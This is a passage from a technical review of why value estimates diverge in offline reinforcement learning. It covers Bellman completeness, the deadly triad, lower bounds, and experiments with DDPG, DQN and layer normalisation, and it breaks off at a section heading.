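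In ordinary supervised learning, realisability is enough because the target stays fixed. In approximate value iteration, each round has a new target, computed from the previous estimate. Jiang and Xie explain that the function class must be able to represent each of those targets for the algorithm to imitate exact value iteration.

They also point out that a richer class can violate completeness more than a smaller one. In the two-state process, a class that contains only the zero function is complete, because the Bellman update of zero is zero. Adding the function $(1, 2)$ breaks completeness, because its update, $(1.8, 1.8)$, is outside the class. Allowing every pair of values restores completeness. Adding features to fix a poor fit can therefore make the algorithm less stable.

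Some processes make completeness easy to satisfy. In a low-rank process with known features, the probability of each next state is $\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')$. For any next-state values $V$, the expected next value is then

$$\sum_{s'}\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s')\,V(s') = \phi(s,a)^\top\Big(\sum_{s'}\psi(s')\,V(s')\Big)$$

which is linear in $\phi$ whatever $V$ is. If the rewards are linear in $\phi$ too, the linear class is complete. Nothing of the kind holds for an arbitrary set of features.

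But a class that fails completeness doesn't always cause divergence either. The same two-state model converges at $p = 0.9$. Gordon (1995) identified a family of methods, called averagers, that converge even when completeness fails. An averager sets each estimate to a weighted average of the targets, with non-negative weights that don't depend on the targets. Nearest-neighbour methods with fixed neighbours are one example. Averaging can't increase the largest difference between two sets of targets, and the discount factor shrinks it, so each round brings any two sets of estimates closer together. Least squares can increase this difference. In the two-state process at $p = 0.5$, it gives state 2 an estimate 1.2 times as high as either target. With a discount factor of 0.9, that estimate grows by a factor of $1.2 \times 0.9 = 1.08$ each round.

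Tsitsiklis and Van Roy prove convergence for a simple averager that sorts states into groups and keeps one value per group. As long as the algorithm keeps updating every group, it converges for any sampling distribution within each group, even one that only ever samples a single state. If the true optimal values within any group differ by at most $e$, the estimates are within $e/(1-\gamma)$ of the truth, or $10e$ for $\gamma = 0.9$. If the data covers only unrepresentative states, the error can be closer to that limit.

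Another way to avoid divergence is to minimise the Bellman error directly, using a single loss instead of a sequence of regressions. In the two-state process, this gives $w = 0$ at once. However, a batch usually has only one next state for each record. When transitions are random, the squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and its recorded target therefore overestimates the squared Bellman error, on average, by the variance of the target.

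Suppose two next states are equally likely and have estimated values 0 and $v$. The extra term is $\gamma^2v^2/4$, so the algorithm can lower its loss by making $v$ smaller, even when $v$ is correct. Baird (1995) proposed drawing two independent next states for each state-action pair, which requires a simulator. According to Jiang and Xie, Antos and co-authors (2008) instead used a second regression to estimate the variance and subtract it. That regression needs a function class that contains the Bellman updates, which is again Bellman completeness if the value function uses the same class.

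### The deadly triad

Sutton and Barto named the combination of off-policy data, function approximation and bootstrapping the "deadly triad". The two-state process has all three at $p = 0.5$, and removing any one of them stops the divergence.

- If the data have the same distribution as the policy's occupancy, then $p = \gamma = 0.9$ and the multiplier is 0.92. Such data give a multiplier below 1 for every $\gamma$ below 1.
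- If each state has its own table entry, the estimate for state 2 shrinks by a factor of 0.9 in each round, and state 1 follows it.
- If the targets are complete recorded returns, which are all zero, the first regression gives $w = 0$.

Batch algorithms usually combine all three. They are used because the data are off-policy, they need function approximation when the state space is large, and they bootstrap because complete returns would only measure how good the behaviour policy was. But the combination isn't always unstable. At $p = 0.7$, the data are still off-policy, but the multiplier is 0.99, so the estimates converge, though slowly.

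Off-policy data can also cover the states well. The equal split in the two-state process differs from the occupancy of 0.1 and 0.9, but it provides plenty of data on both states. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy (1997) found in *Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning* that linear temporal-difference learning, which updates its weights a little after each transition, converges when it samples states at their long-run frequencies under the policy. It can diverge when the sampling frequencies are chosen without regard to the dynamics of the process. Having some data on every state therefore isn't enough to meet their condition for convergence.

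Baird (1995) gave a harsher example in which the algorithm updates every state equally often and all rewards are zero. His linear model has one more weight than there are states and can represent any value function, so its class is Bellman complete. Fitted Q iteration would converge because each regression could match its targets exactly. The algorithm in Baird's example diverges because it takes only a small step towards the targets before recomputing them, and a step for one state changes the weights it shares with others. Completeness therefore prevents divergence when an algorithm finishes each regression, but may not when it recomputes the targets before finishing.

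### An action missing from the data

The effect of missing data is easier to see with a single state that always leads back to itself. It has two actions, but the data contain only action 1, which always gives a reward of 1. Repeating action 1 forever is worth 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$. A linear model gives action 1 the value $w$ and action 2 the value $1.2w$.

As long as $w$ is positive, the maximum in the target selects action 2. Regression then fits $w$ to the records of action 1:

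$$w_{k+1} = 1 + 0.9\times 1.2\,w_k = 1 + 1.08\,w_k$$

Starting from zero, $w$ is above 27,000 after 100 rounds. If the target used only recorded actions, the update would be $w_{k+1} = 1 + 0.9w_k$, which converges to 10. The action missing from the data therefore contributes to the divergence in this example.

The function class contributes too. If it contained the optimal values, some positive $w$ would satisfy $w = 1 + 1.08w$, and none does. The model is therefore misspecified, whatever action 2 really does. The outcome depends on how the model extrapolates to the missing action:

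| Modelled value of action 2 | Update for $w$ | Final estimate for action 1 | Action chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.8w$ | $1 + 0.9w$ | 10 | 1 |
| $1.1w$ | $1 + 0.99w$ | 100 | 2 |
| $1.2w$ | $1 + 1.08w$ | grows without bound | 2 |

Every row has the same data and an infinite concentrability coefficient, but the estimates diverge only if the model values the missing action at more than $1/\gamma$, or about 1.11, times the recorded one. In the middle row, they converge to a value that could be correct. If action 2 gave a reward of 11 each time, action 1 would be worth 100 and action 2 would be worth 110. If action 2 gave nothing, the policy that always takes it would earn nothing. We could not distinguish these cases from records of action 1, however many we had.

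Limiting the estimates to a plausible range stops their growth but does not correct the policy. Suppose every reward is known to be between 0 and 1, so no value can exceed 10, and the function class respects that limit. Then $w$ settles at 8.3 and the estimated value of action 2 is 10. Every estimate is now possible, but the greedy policy still chooses action 2, which has no records.

If action 2 gives no reward and leads back to the same state, adding records of it keeps the multiplier above 1 until they make up about 36% of the data. With an even split, the estimates converge, but to 15.6 for action 1 and 18.75 for action 2, when the optimal values are 10 and 9. The algorithm still picks action 2, the worse action, because the model always assigns it the higher value when $w$ is positive.

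### Policy iteration

*Convergence and Divergence* describes value iteration as off-policy and policy iteration as on-policy. Policy iteration can avoid the problem if each new policy collects its own data, but in batch learning every evaluation uses the same fixed dataset.

The evaluation step can therefore diverge by itself. The two-state process has only one policy, so fitted policy evaluation and fitted Q iteration perform the same calculation. At $p = 0.5$, the first evaluation never converges, so the algorithm never reaches its first improvement step. Jiang and Xie use this example to show that evaluation can diverge even with unlimited data, exact regression and a class that contains the true value function.

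The divergence comes partly from iterating. For a linear class, an algorithm can instead solve directly for the weights that another iteration would leave unchanged. In the two-state process, the solution is $w = 0$, except at $p = 2/3$, where every $w$ satisfies the equation. When $p$ is close to $2/3$, small errors in the data can produce large errors in the solution.

When each evaluation has a finite answer, the improvement loop can still fail to settle. The example with the missing action shows this if we solve each evaluation directly:

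1. For the policy that always takes action 1, $w = 1 + 0.9w$. The estimates are 10 for action 1 and 12 for action 2, so the improved policy takes action 2.
2. For the policy that always takes action 2, $w = 1 + 1.08w$. The solution is $w = -12.5$, which gives estimates of −12.5 for action 1 and −15 for action 2. The improved policy takes action 1, and the cycle starts again.

If action 2 gives no reward, the returned policy earns either 10 or nothing, depending on the round in which the algorithm stops. The values don't grow from one cycle to the next. With finitely many states and actions there are finitely many greedy policies, and on a fixed dataset each policy always gets the same fitted values, so the sequence of policies must eventually settle or repeat.

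Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved a limit on how bad this oscillation can be. If every evaluation is within $\varepsilon$ of the true values at every state-action pair, the loss of the policies eventually stays within

$$\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $180\varepsilon$, so with an error of 0.01 the loss is at most 1.8. In the two-action cycle, the largest error is 15, the difference between the estimate of −15 and the true value of zero. The bound is then 2,700, although the actual loss never exceeds 10. If the evaluation diverges, no finite $\varepsilon$ exists and the bound does not limit the loss.

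Approximate policy iteration can oscillate even with good coverage and on-policy data. Lecture slides by Stone cite an example from Koller and Parr (2000) in which policy iteration fails to converge even though each least-squares evaluation uses the current policy's state distribution. Improving the policy changes that distribution, so the next regression balances errors across states differently.

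### Lower bounds for any algorithm

Two results limit how much a better algorithm could help without Bellman completeness. They prove that no algorithm can succeed on every problem in a certain family unless it has an enormous dataset.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, study problems with $H$ steps and a linear model with $d$ features. They assume that the model can represent the true value function of every policy, which is stronger than ordinary realisability. They also assume that the data cover all directions in feature space as evenly as possible. For a single step, these conditions would make ordinary least squares accurate with a moderate amount of data. For $H$ steps, estimating the value of a policy to within a constant error can take a number of samples of the order of

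$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^H$$

With eight features, the construction has four ordinary states and one special state at each step. Action 1 leads from any state to the special state at the next step, and action 2 leads to the next state of the same kind. The data contain only the ordinary states. The feature vector of the special state is half the sum of the vectors for action 1 in the four ordinary states. If action 1 has value $v$ in each ordinary state, a linear value function gives the special state a value of $4v/2 = 2v$.

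Action 1 in an ordinary state gives no reward before the last step, so its value equals that of the next special state. This value therefore doubles with each step back from the end. The error of an algorithm that works backwards by linear regression also doubles with each step, because the algorithm can estimate the special state's value only from the ordinary states.

In the last step, the ordinary states give a reward of 1 or −1, with a mean of either zero or $2^{-H}$. The starting state, a special state, is worth 0 if the mean is zero and 1 if it is $2^{-H}$. To distinguish the two cases, an algorithm has to detect a mean of $2^{-H}$ in these rewards, which takes about $4^H$ samples. For 13 steps, the nonzero mean is 1/8,192 and the algorithm needs on the order of 67 million samples.

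The regression estimate in this example is correct on average, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. This isn't strictly divergence, since the estimation stops after $H$ steps, but the error grows in the same way as in the two-state process, where each round multiplied it by a fixed factor.

The result also applies to choosing a policy. Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a guaranteed reward of 0.5 and entering the hard problem. An algorithm that can't tell whether the hard problem is worth 0 or 1 can't reliably choose the better option.

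Their result is compatible with Liu and colleagues' diagnosis, because the special states lie outside the support of the data and the density ratio is infinite. It shows that covering every feature direction can't replace covering the states themselves unless the linear class meets a stronger condition, such as completeness for the policy being evaluated, in which case a polynomial number of samples is enough.

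Foster and colleagues show that learning can fail even when coverage is good. They construct a family of problems with two actions, a classical coefficient of at most 16, and a class of two functions that contains the value function of every policy. With $S$ states, any algorithm that has fewer than a constant times $S^{1/3}$ samples loses a constant fraction of the largest possible return on at least one of these problems. For $10^{18}$ states, $S^{1/3}$ is a million. Because $S$ can be arbitrarily large, no sample size that depends only on the coefficient, the horizon and the size of the class can be enough for every problem. This confirmed a conjecture by Chen and Jiang.

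The difficulty in their construction comes from what they call over-coverage, meaning that the data include states that no policy can reach. These states create misleading correlations with the states that policies can reach. The algorithm can't discard them, because some policy does reach them in other problems of the same family. The result holds even with a horizon of three steps, so it doesn't depend on errors growing over a long horizon.

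Hospital records come from actual treatment decisions, which rules out states that no policy can reach. Foster and colleagues therefore prove a second bound for data collected by a mixture of policies, possibly at different time steps. The required number of samples is then of the order of

$$\min\left\{\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2},\; 2^{C/32},\; 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}\right\}$$

where $C$ is at least 64 and limits the concentrability coefficient. For $\gamma = 0.95$, the last term is about one million, and the middle term reaches the same size at $C = 640$. At $C = 64$ the middle term is only 4, so the bound means little for data with good coverage. It still rules out a guarantee that is polynomial in the coefficient and the horizon and independent of the number of states.

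Both papers' results concern the number of samples needed, so they also apply to algorithms that never diverge. They don't show that a typical dataset is this difficult, and they don't rule out success under other assumptions. For example, approximate policy iteration can succeed if the data has good coverage, the function class contains every policy's value function, and a simulator can start from states in the data.

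Zhan and colleagues avoid the lower bounds in the batch setting by adding a second function class, which models density ratios. Their algorithm, PRO-RL, solves for a policy's occupancy with a penalty for departing from the data distribution. It does not need Bellman completeness, and the data need to cover only the best policy under the penalised objective. However, the two classes must contain that policy's density ratio and the corresponding value function. In the construction by Foster and colleagues, a class containing the right density ratio would have to be so large that the sample size would again depend on the number of states.

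### When poor coverage makes divergence more likely

For linear regression and a fixed policy, we can calculate how close the data must be to the policy to guarantee convergence. If we draw a pair $(s,a)$ from $\mu$, follow the process for one step and let the policy choose the next action, the resulting pair has a distribution $\mu'$. We write $c$ for the largest ratio $\mu'/\mu$.

Take two functions in the class whose difference is $h$. Their targets differ by $\gamma$ times the expected value of $h$ at the next pair, so the mean squared difference between the targets is at most

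$$\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu'}[h^2] \le \gamma^2 c\,\mathbb{E}_\mu[h^2]$$

Least squares on a linear class can't increase this difference. Each round therefore multiplies the root mean square distance between two estimates by at most $\gamma\sqrt{c}$, and the estimates converge if

$$c < \frac{1}{\gamma^2}$$

The limit is 1.23 for $\gamma = 0.9$, 1.11 for $\gamma = 0.95$ and 1.02 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A coefficient of 2 is excellent coverage in the error bounds, but it is far above all three limits. Data with the policy's own long-run frequencies are safe because they have $c = 1$. In the two-state process, $c$ is $1/p$, so the condition guarantees convergence when $p$ is above 0.81. The estimates converge for any $p$ above 2/3, but the condition is stricter because it has to guarantee convergence for every linear class.

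Wang and colleagues use a similar ratio in their analysis, comparing the features of next state-action pairs with those in the data at each step. Their error bound contains the product of these ratios over all steps. Over 13 steps, a ratio of 1.1 at each step gives a product of about 3.5, while a ratio of 2 gives 8,192.

Poor coverage makes divergence more likely when it affects pairs that the targets use. In the two-state process, removing records of state 2 raises the multiplier from 1.08 at $p = 0.5$ to 1.52 at $p = 0.1$, and to 1.8 when state 2 is missing. Removing records of state 1 lowers it. Starting from an equal split, either change increases the concentrability coefficient, so the coefficient doesn't distinguish between them.

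If the data has no records of a state-action pair that the targets use, then $c$ is infinite and the data can't correct that pair's value. Whether the estimates diverge then depends on the function class and the discount factor. A model that extrapolates a value 1.05 times as high as the recorded one is stable at $\gamma = 0.9$ but unstable at $\gamma = 0.99$, because $1.05 \times 0.99$ is greater than 1. Taking a maximum over actions adds to the risk, because it picks the missing action when the model's estimate for it is higher than for the recorded ones.

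The explanation by Liu and colleagues is therefore plausible when the targets depend on missing actions and the model extrapolates steeply. It fails for the two-state process, where the estimates diverge even on a dataset with the best possible coefficient. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could restrict the targets to well-recorded pairs without changing the function class. If the estimates still grow, as they would in the two-state process, missing data can't be the whole cause.

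## What experiments with neural networks show

Hand-built examples prove that these failures can happen, and experiments with neural networks test whether they happen with ordinary algorithms. Most of these experiments use simulated robots or video games, where researchers can run the learned policy afterwards and compare its actual return with the estimate.

### Two learners with the same data

Fujimoto and colleagues used Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward. An action is a set of three motor torques, each of which can take any value in a range, so an algorithm can't find the maximum by comparing every action. Deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the algorithm they tested, trains a second network for this job. The first network, the critic, estimates values and learns from the targets

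$$r + \gamma\,Q_{\text{old}}(s', \pi(s'))$$

where $Q_{\text{old}}$ is a slowly updated copy of the critic, known as a target network. The second network, the actor, is the policy $\pi$. Each training step adjusts the actor to raise the average of $Q(s,\pi(s))$ over the recorded states. The actor therefore drifts towards any action that the critic overrates, including actions the data don't contain.

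The researchers trained DDPG on three batches, with no interaction of its own:

- **Final buffer:** everything an online DDPG agent experienced in one million steps of training, with strong random noise (0.5) added to its actions.
- **Concurrent:** the experience of an online agent with weaker noise (0.1). The batch learner trained alongside it, from the same growing buffer.
- **Imitation:** one million transitions from an agent that had finished training.

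In all three cases the batch learner performed much worse than the agent that collected the data, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. With the imitation batch, the actor quickly moved from the expert's actions to others whose value the critic overestimated, and it never learned the task.

The concurrent batch gives the most informative comparison. Both agents ran the same algorithm on the same transitions, so neither the amount nor the quality of the data can explain why the batch agent did worse in every trial. The agents started with different network weights, and only the online agent trained on the results of its own actions. Its value estimates stayed stable. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference between the two initial policies is enough for extrapolation error to seriously reduce performance. The experiment doesn't distinguish missing data from another cause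 they list, a regression that gives most weight to common state-action pairs.

More noise spreads the recorded actions further from the policy's choice. If 0.1 and 0.5 are standard deviations, then under the weaker noise an action that differs from the choice by 0.5 in one torque is about 270,000 times less likely than the choice itself, and under the stronger noise it is only 1.6 times less likely. The final buffer therefore covered nearby actions much better, but the batch learner's estimates were still highly unstable.

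### More data from the same policy

A larger dataset may not fix the problem. In *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019) trained soft actor-critic, a relative of DDPG that also rewards randomness in the policy, on different amounts of data. The data came from an expert policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. The learned policies had negative returns, but their estimated values were positive and so large that the researchers plotted them on a logarithmic scale. Adding samples didn't close the gap, so they concluded that ordinary overfitting couldn't fully explain it.

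Their analysis bounds the error $\zeta_k$ of the value estimate after round $k$:

$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma\max_{a'}\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\big]$$

Here $\delta_k$ is the difference between the new estimate and the exact Bellman update of the previous one. Training reduces $\delta_k$ only at recorded state-action pairs, but the maximum in the second term covers every action, so more expert records don't necessarily reduce the total error.

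A larger dataset contains a wider range of actions, but the range grows slowly. With normally distributed noise, the largest of 1,000 deviations in one direction averages about 3.2 standard deviations, and the largest of a million averages about 4.9. A thousand times as much data therefore extends the range by about half, and very little of the data lies near the edge.

The HalfCheetah experiment used records from one expert, so it did not test whether the same number of records from more varied policies would help. Researchers later disagreed about this question, based on experiments with video games.

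### Atari games with one policy or many

The robot experiments involve continuous actions, so no dataset can include every choice. In *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019) used Atari games, where the player has a short list of joystick actions. They trained a deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning with a neural network, for 10 million steps. This partly trained policy then collected 10 million new transitions in each of nine games.

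Three standard algorithms learned from these batches: DQN itself; QR-DQN, which estimates the distribution of possible returns instead of only the average; and REM, which trains on random mixtures of many value estimates. All three performed poorly, even though they had made four times as many training updates as the online DQN. QR-DQN was the best of them, but it generally did worse than the policy that had collected the data, even with that policy's random moves included.

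The policy that collected the data acted at random on 20% of steps in most episodes and on 0.1% in the rest, or about 16% of steps overall. Even with 18 joystick actions, the most that an Atari game has, each action had a probability of roughly 0.9% or more at a typical step, so every action had support. But a state is a set of recent screen images, which rarely repeats exactly in many games. For most states, the batch contains the result of only one action, and the network has to estimate the results of the others from similar screens.

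Drops in performance coincided with value estimates diverging, sometimes downwards. KL-control, a batch method that keeps its policy close to the recorded one, often started well and then failed as its estimates fell. It did well in Enduro and Seaquest, the games where its estimates stayed stable.

Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi reported a much more favourable result in *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Their data was the entire training history of an online DQN, 50 million transitions per game, collected as its policy gradually improved from random play. QR-DQN trained only on this data outperformed the online DQN in most games, although plain DQN trained on the same data usually did worse than the online DQN. The better methods performed similarly with a random tenth of the data, but a random hundredth was too little.

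A tenth of that history is five million transitions, half the size of the single-policy batches. This suggests that the variety of the data matters more than the amount, although the two studies also differ in other ways. One possible reason is that an online DQN tries many of the actions it overrates, so its history includes results that were worse than it estimated. A second network of the same design may overrate similar actions and can learn from those results.

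But a full training history isn't always enough, because DDPG failed on the final buffer for Hopper, which was also the full history of an online learner. That history had one million transitions, compared with 50 million for Atari, and the actions were continuous. The Atari results therefore show that ordinary value-based methods can work without new data under favourable conditions. Hospital records rarely meet those conditions, since treatment rules may change over the years but don't start out random.

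### Estimates beyond the possible maximum

Training has to stop at some point, so no experiment can show that value estimates grow without limit. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues instead checked whether estimates exceeded the largest possible true value. They limited all rewards to between −1 and 1 and set $\gamma$ to 0.99, so no true value could be larger in size than 100. They called growth past this limit soft divergence. Unbounded divergence would eventually produce numbers too large for the computer to represent.

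The study tested 336 versions of DQN on 57 Atari games, running each version three times per game, for more than 57,000 runs in total. With plain Q-learning, the value estimates passed the limit of 100 in 61% of its runs. They often rose above a million, then usually fell back below 100. The estimates did not grow without bound in any run of any version.

The versions computed their targets differently, which helps to separate two causes of instability. Plain Q-learning uses its current network both to select the next action and to value it. Inverse double Q-learning selects the action with an older copy of the network but still values it with the current one. This reduces maximisation bias without the stabilising effect of a fixed target, and the rate of soft divergence fell to 33%. The two versions that valued the next action with an older copy had the lowest rates. Both selecting overrated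 actions and bootstrapping on a network that changes with every update therefore contributed to the instability.

Larger networks showed soft divergence more often, although van Hasselt and colleagues had expected them to be more stable because a sufficiently flexible network might behave like a table. Soft divergence was rarer with longer multi-step targets, which add up several recorded rewards before using an estimate. It was more common when training concentrated on transitions with large errors, since this moved the training distribution further from the policy's own.

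They also explored why estimates might recover by adding one learnable parameter $u$ to the linear model that diverges in the two-state process. The two states then have the values $w(1+u)$ and $w(2+u)$. The estimates first grew as if they were diverging, then returned to the correct value of zero. The extra parameter lets the model represent any two different values, which almost removes the failure of Bellman completeness. A neural network has many more adjustable parameters, so it may recover in a similar way, but this small example doesn't prove that it did in the games.

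These networks collected new data throughout training, which could correct some of their errors, and some of the settings were deliberately unstable. The 61% average across settings therefore isn't an estimate of how often batch learning diverges.

Chu, Gottumukkala and Barhorst (2025), in *Towards an Adaptive Social Game-Playing Robot*, recorded a small batch dataset of five people playing checkers against a robot that could change its facial expression and the difficulty of the game. The problem has 18 states and nine actions, or 162 state-action pairs. The 232 recorded steps cover 63% of these pairs, with an average of just over two steps per covered pair.

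The researchers trained six algorithms with 48 settings each on three different splits of the participants, for a total of 864 runs. Since rewards lay between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ was 0.99, the largest possible value was again 100. Neural fitted Q iteration, the method in the 2005 paper that Liu and co-authors cite as evidence of divergence, produced estimates that averaged 29.75 and reached 323.68. These figures make the algorithm look more accurate than it typically was, because the researchers took each run's result from the point in training where the error was smallest.

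| Algorithm | Mean estimated value at the start | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Double DQN | 0.39 | 0.65 |
| DQN | 0.75 | 1.07 |
| Soft actor-critic | 2.24 | 3.31 |
| Neural fitted Q iteration | 29.75 | 323.68 |

Chu and colleagues compare these estimates with −1.36, the average discounted return in the data. But the robot had acted at random, and a better policy could earn more, so the lower estimates in the table might be correct, though 323.68 can't be. If the values had been stored in a table with 162 entries that started at zero, they would never have exceeded 100 on these data, so the network must have contributed to the error. Chu and colleagues suggest that the algorithm diverged because it had no target network. Their version recomputes its targets from a network that is still changing, whereas standard fitted Q iteration keeps them fixed until each regression finishes.

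### Good features and passive learners

A network has to learn useful features and accurate values at the same time, so poor features might cause the errors. Wang, Wu and colleagues tested this in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation* (2021). They took features from networks already trained on the same task and used fitted Q iteration with linear regression to estimate the value of a fixed policy. They took no maximum over actions, so the procedure did not select overrated ones.

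The errors still grew substantially from round to round unless the data were very close to the policy's own distribution. Adding records from weaker or random policies to the dataset could make the estimates worse, whereas extra data usually help in supervised learning with a suitable model.

This is consistent with the strict convergence condition for linear regression, which can fail even when the data has excellent coverage. The experiments suggest that the condition matters outside worst-case analysis, and that good features for the final values don't guarantee stable updates along the way.

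*The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021) repeated the comparison of two learners on Atari games. An active DQN played the games, while a passive DQN with different initial weights trained on the same transitions in the same order. The passive network usually played much worse.

The researchers then varied the training targets. The passive network still did worse than the active one when it used the active network's targets, so errors from bootstrapping on its own estimates can't be the whole explanation. They identified the combination of function approximation and a fixed data distribution as the strongest factor. Letting the passive network collect even a small share of the data considerably narrowed the gap between the two networks.

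This qualifies the explanation by Kumar and colleagues, who emphasise errors that accumulate through bootstrapping. Bootstrapping can greatly enlarge an error, but a greedy choice can be wrong without it, as in the single decision with 21 actions. If a passive network slightly overestimates the value of one rarely taken action, its greedy policy may select that action, even if the average error over the data is tiny.

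### Predicting divergence from the network

Whether a linear model diverges depends on how updating it at recorded pairs changes its values at the next pairs. Yue, Lu and colleagues extended this idea to neural networks in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL* (2023).

A small training step that raises the value of a pair $x$ also changes the value of another pair $x'$. To a first approximation, the change is proportional to

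$$K(x',x) = \nabla_\theta Q(x')^\top\,\nabla_\theta Q(x)$$

where $\nabla_\theta Q$ lists how sensitive the value is to each weight in the network. This measure of similarity is the neural tangent kernel. Let $X$ be the recorded pairs and $X'$ the next pairs that the policy selects, and let $u$ be the differences between the targets and the current estimates. When the network takes very small steps, and $K$ and the selected actions stay roughly constant,

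$$\frac{du}{dt} = \big[\gamma K(X',X) - K(X,X)\big]\,u$$

The term $K(X,X)$ moves the estimates towards their targets, while $\gamma K(X',X)$ moves the targets. If the matrix $\gamma K(X',X) - K(X,X)$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, some pattern of errors grows exponentially. Yue and colleagues call this self-excitation.

The one-state example with a missing action is the simplest case. The recorded action had the value $w$ and the missing one $1.2w$, so the sensitivities to $w$ are 1 and 1.2. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the expression is

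$$0.9\times 1.2 - 1 = 0.08$$

which is positive, so the estimates diverge.

Yue and colleagues computed the largest eigenvalue during training and could tell early whether a run would diverge. With plain stochastic gradient descent, they could also predict how fast the values would grow and roughly when training would crash. The calculation uses the network's sensitivities at recorded pairs and at those the policy selects. It doesn't use the concentrability coefficient, but missing data still affect the result because the network can extrapolate freely where it has no data.

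They also found a remedy that changes neither the dataset nor the policy. Layer normalisation rescales the $d$ values in a network layer for each input, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. The sum of their squares is then $d$, whatever the input. If a final layer with weights $v$ computes the value directly from these outputs, and there is no other scaling or constant term, then

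$$|Q(s,a)| \le \sqrt{d}\,\lVert v\rVert$$

for every action, including missing ones. For a layer of 256 units, the limit is 16 times the length of $v$. An ordinary network with the common ReLU activation has no such limit for given weights, because it extrapolates along straight lines far from the data.

For a single recorded pair, normalisation prevents the runaway update if only the final layer learns. It gives the feature vectors of the recorded and next pairs the same length, so their inner product can't exceed that length squared. The expression in the one-state example would then be at most $0.9 - 1 = -0.1$. Yue and colleagues report that layer normalisation prevented divergence in their experiments and improved the returns, even in some difficult tests with only 1% of the usual transitions.

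Normalising the features doesn't guarantee stability when the data contain several pairs. Suppose the recorded pairs have the feature vectors $(0.995, 0.1)$ and $(0.995, -0.1)$, and their next pairs have the features $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$. All four vectors have length about 1, all rewards are zero, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the current weights are $(0, 1)$, the targets are 0.9 and −0.9. Regression fits them exactly with the weights $(0, 9)$, and each later round multiplies the weights by nine. The weights grow because the recorded vectors differ very little in the second feature, so the model needs a large weight on it to fit opposite targets.

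Layer normalisation can keep one network stable on the same data that makes another diverge, so poor coverage alone doesn't determine whether a network diverges. The early Atari benchmark used networks without layer normalisation, so some of its divergence might have been avoidable. But stable estimates can still be wrong. In the one-state example, limiting the values stopped their growth, but the greedy policy still chose the missing action.

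### Poor returns without runaway values

Many current methods limit the values of unfamiliar actions or avoid evaluating them during training. In *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024), Park, Frans and colleagues asked what still holds such methods back. They looked separately at how the values are learned, how a policy is trained to use them (policy extraction), and how that policy behaves in states that weren't in the data.

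Park and colleagues found that the method used to extract a policy from the value function often affected returns more than the method used to learn the value function. A common extraction method imitates recorded actions, giving more weight to those with high estimated values. Another trains the policy to choose actions with higher estimated values, with a penalty for moving away from the data. The second method often made much better use of the same kind of value function. Policies could also act well in states from the dataset but fail during a test because they reached states outside it.

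These findings are consistent with the early failures, because the value-learning methods in the comparison avoided evaluating actions outside the data, which was the main cause of DDPG's errors. The results do weaken the assumption that overestimated values cause every poor return. A robot might make a small mistake, reach an unfamiliar position and then choose a bad torque, even if its value estimates were accurate throughout the dataset.

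Recent measurements also show that value error and performance can come apart. Zhang and colleagues compared estimated values with the average discounted returns of 1,000 episodes from randomly selected states. They tested TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to an actor-critic method, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the estimated values of unfamiliar actions. The scores below are scaled so that an expert gets about 100:

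| Task | Value error, TD3+BC | Value error, CQL | Score, TD3+BC | Score, CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium data | 132.9 | 36.2 | 48.3 | 47.0 |
| Small ant maze | 86.4 | 54.6 | 78.6 | 74.0 |
| Medium ant maze | 110.1 | 86.1 | 10.6 | 61.2 |
| Large ant maze | 110.9 | 65.8 | 0.2 | 15.8 |

In the first two tasks, the method with the larger error had a slightly higher score. In the two larger mazes, where a simulated four-legged robot has to reach a distant goal, that method did much worse. An error that raises the estimates for all actions in a state equally doesn't change the policy, which may explain some of the mismatch between error and score. The average error doesn't measure whether the estimates rank the actions correctly.

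The two methods have identical scores, to one decimal place, on four of the paper's nine robot-locomotion datasets. This looks like a copying mistake, so the table above leaves those datasets out. The paper doesn't list the actual returns beside the value errors, so we can't express the errors as percentages.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, made a similar comparison on two datasets for Walker2d, a simulated walking robot. Without their correction, the estimates were far from the returns measured in simulation, even though this version already trained its policy to stay close to the data and used the lower of two value estimates in its targets. They plotted the absolute error, which doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low.

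Long tasks remain a problem even with much larger datasets. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025), Park, Frans and colleagues trained batch algorithms on datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. On difficult tasks, many algorithms plateaued far below the best possible performance. The researchers identified the long horizon as the main cause, and methods that shortened it scaled better.

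Multi-step targets are one way to shorten the horizon. Suppose each target adds a constant bias $b$ and the algorithm uses $n$ recorded rewards before it bootstraps. The total bias is

$$b + \gamma^n b + \gamma^{2n}b + \dots = \frac{b}{1-\gamma^n}$$

For $\gamma = 0.99$, this is $100b$ with one-step targets and about $10.5b$ with ten-step targets. The calculation is consistent with van Hasselt and colleagues' finding that soft divergence was less common with longer targets. In batch learning, however, the later rewards in a ten-step target come from the behaviour policy's actions, so without a correction the target can undervalue a good action that was followed by poor ones.

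## Restricting or penalising poorly supported choices

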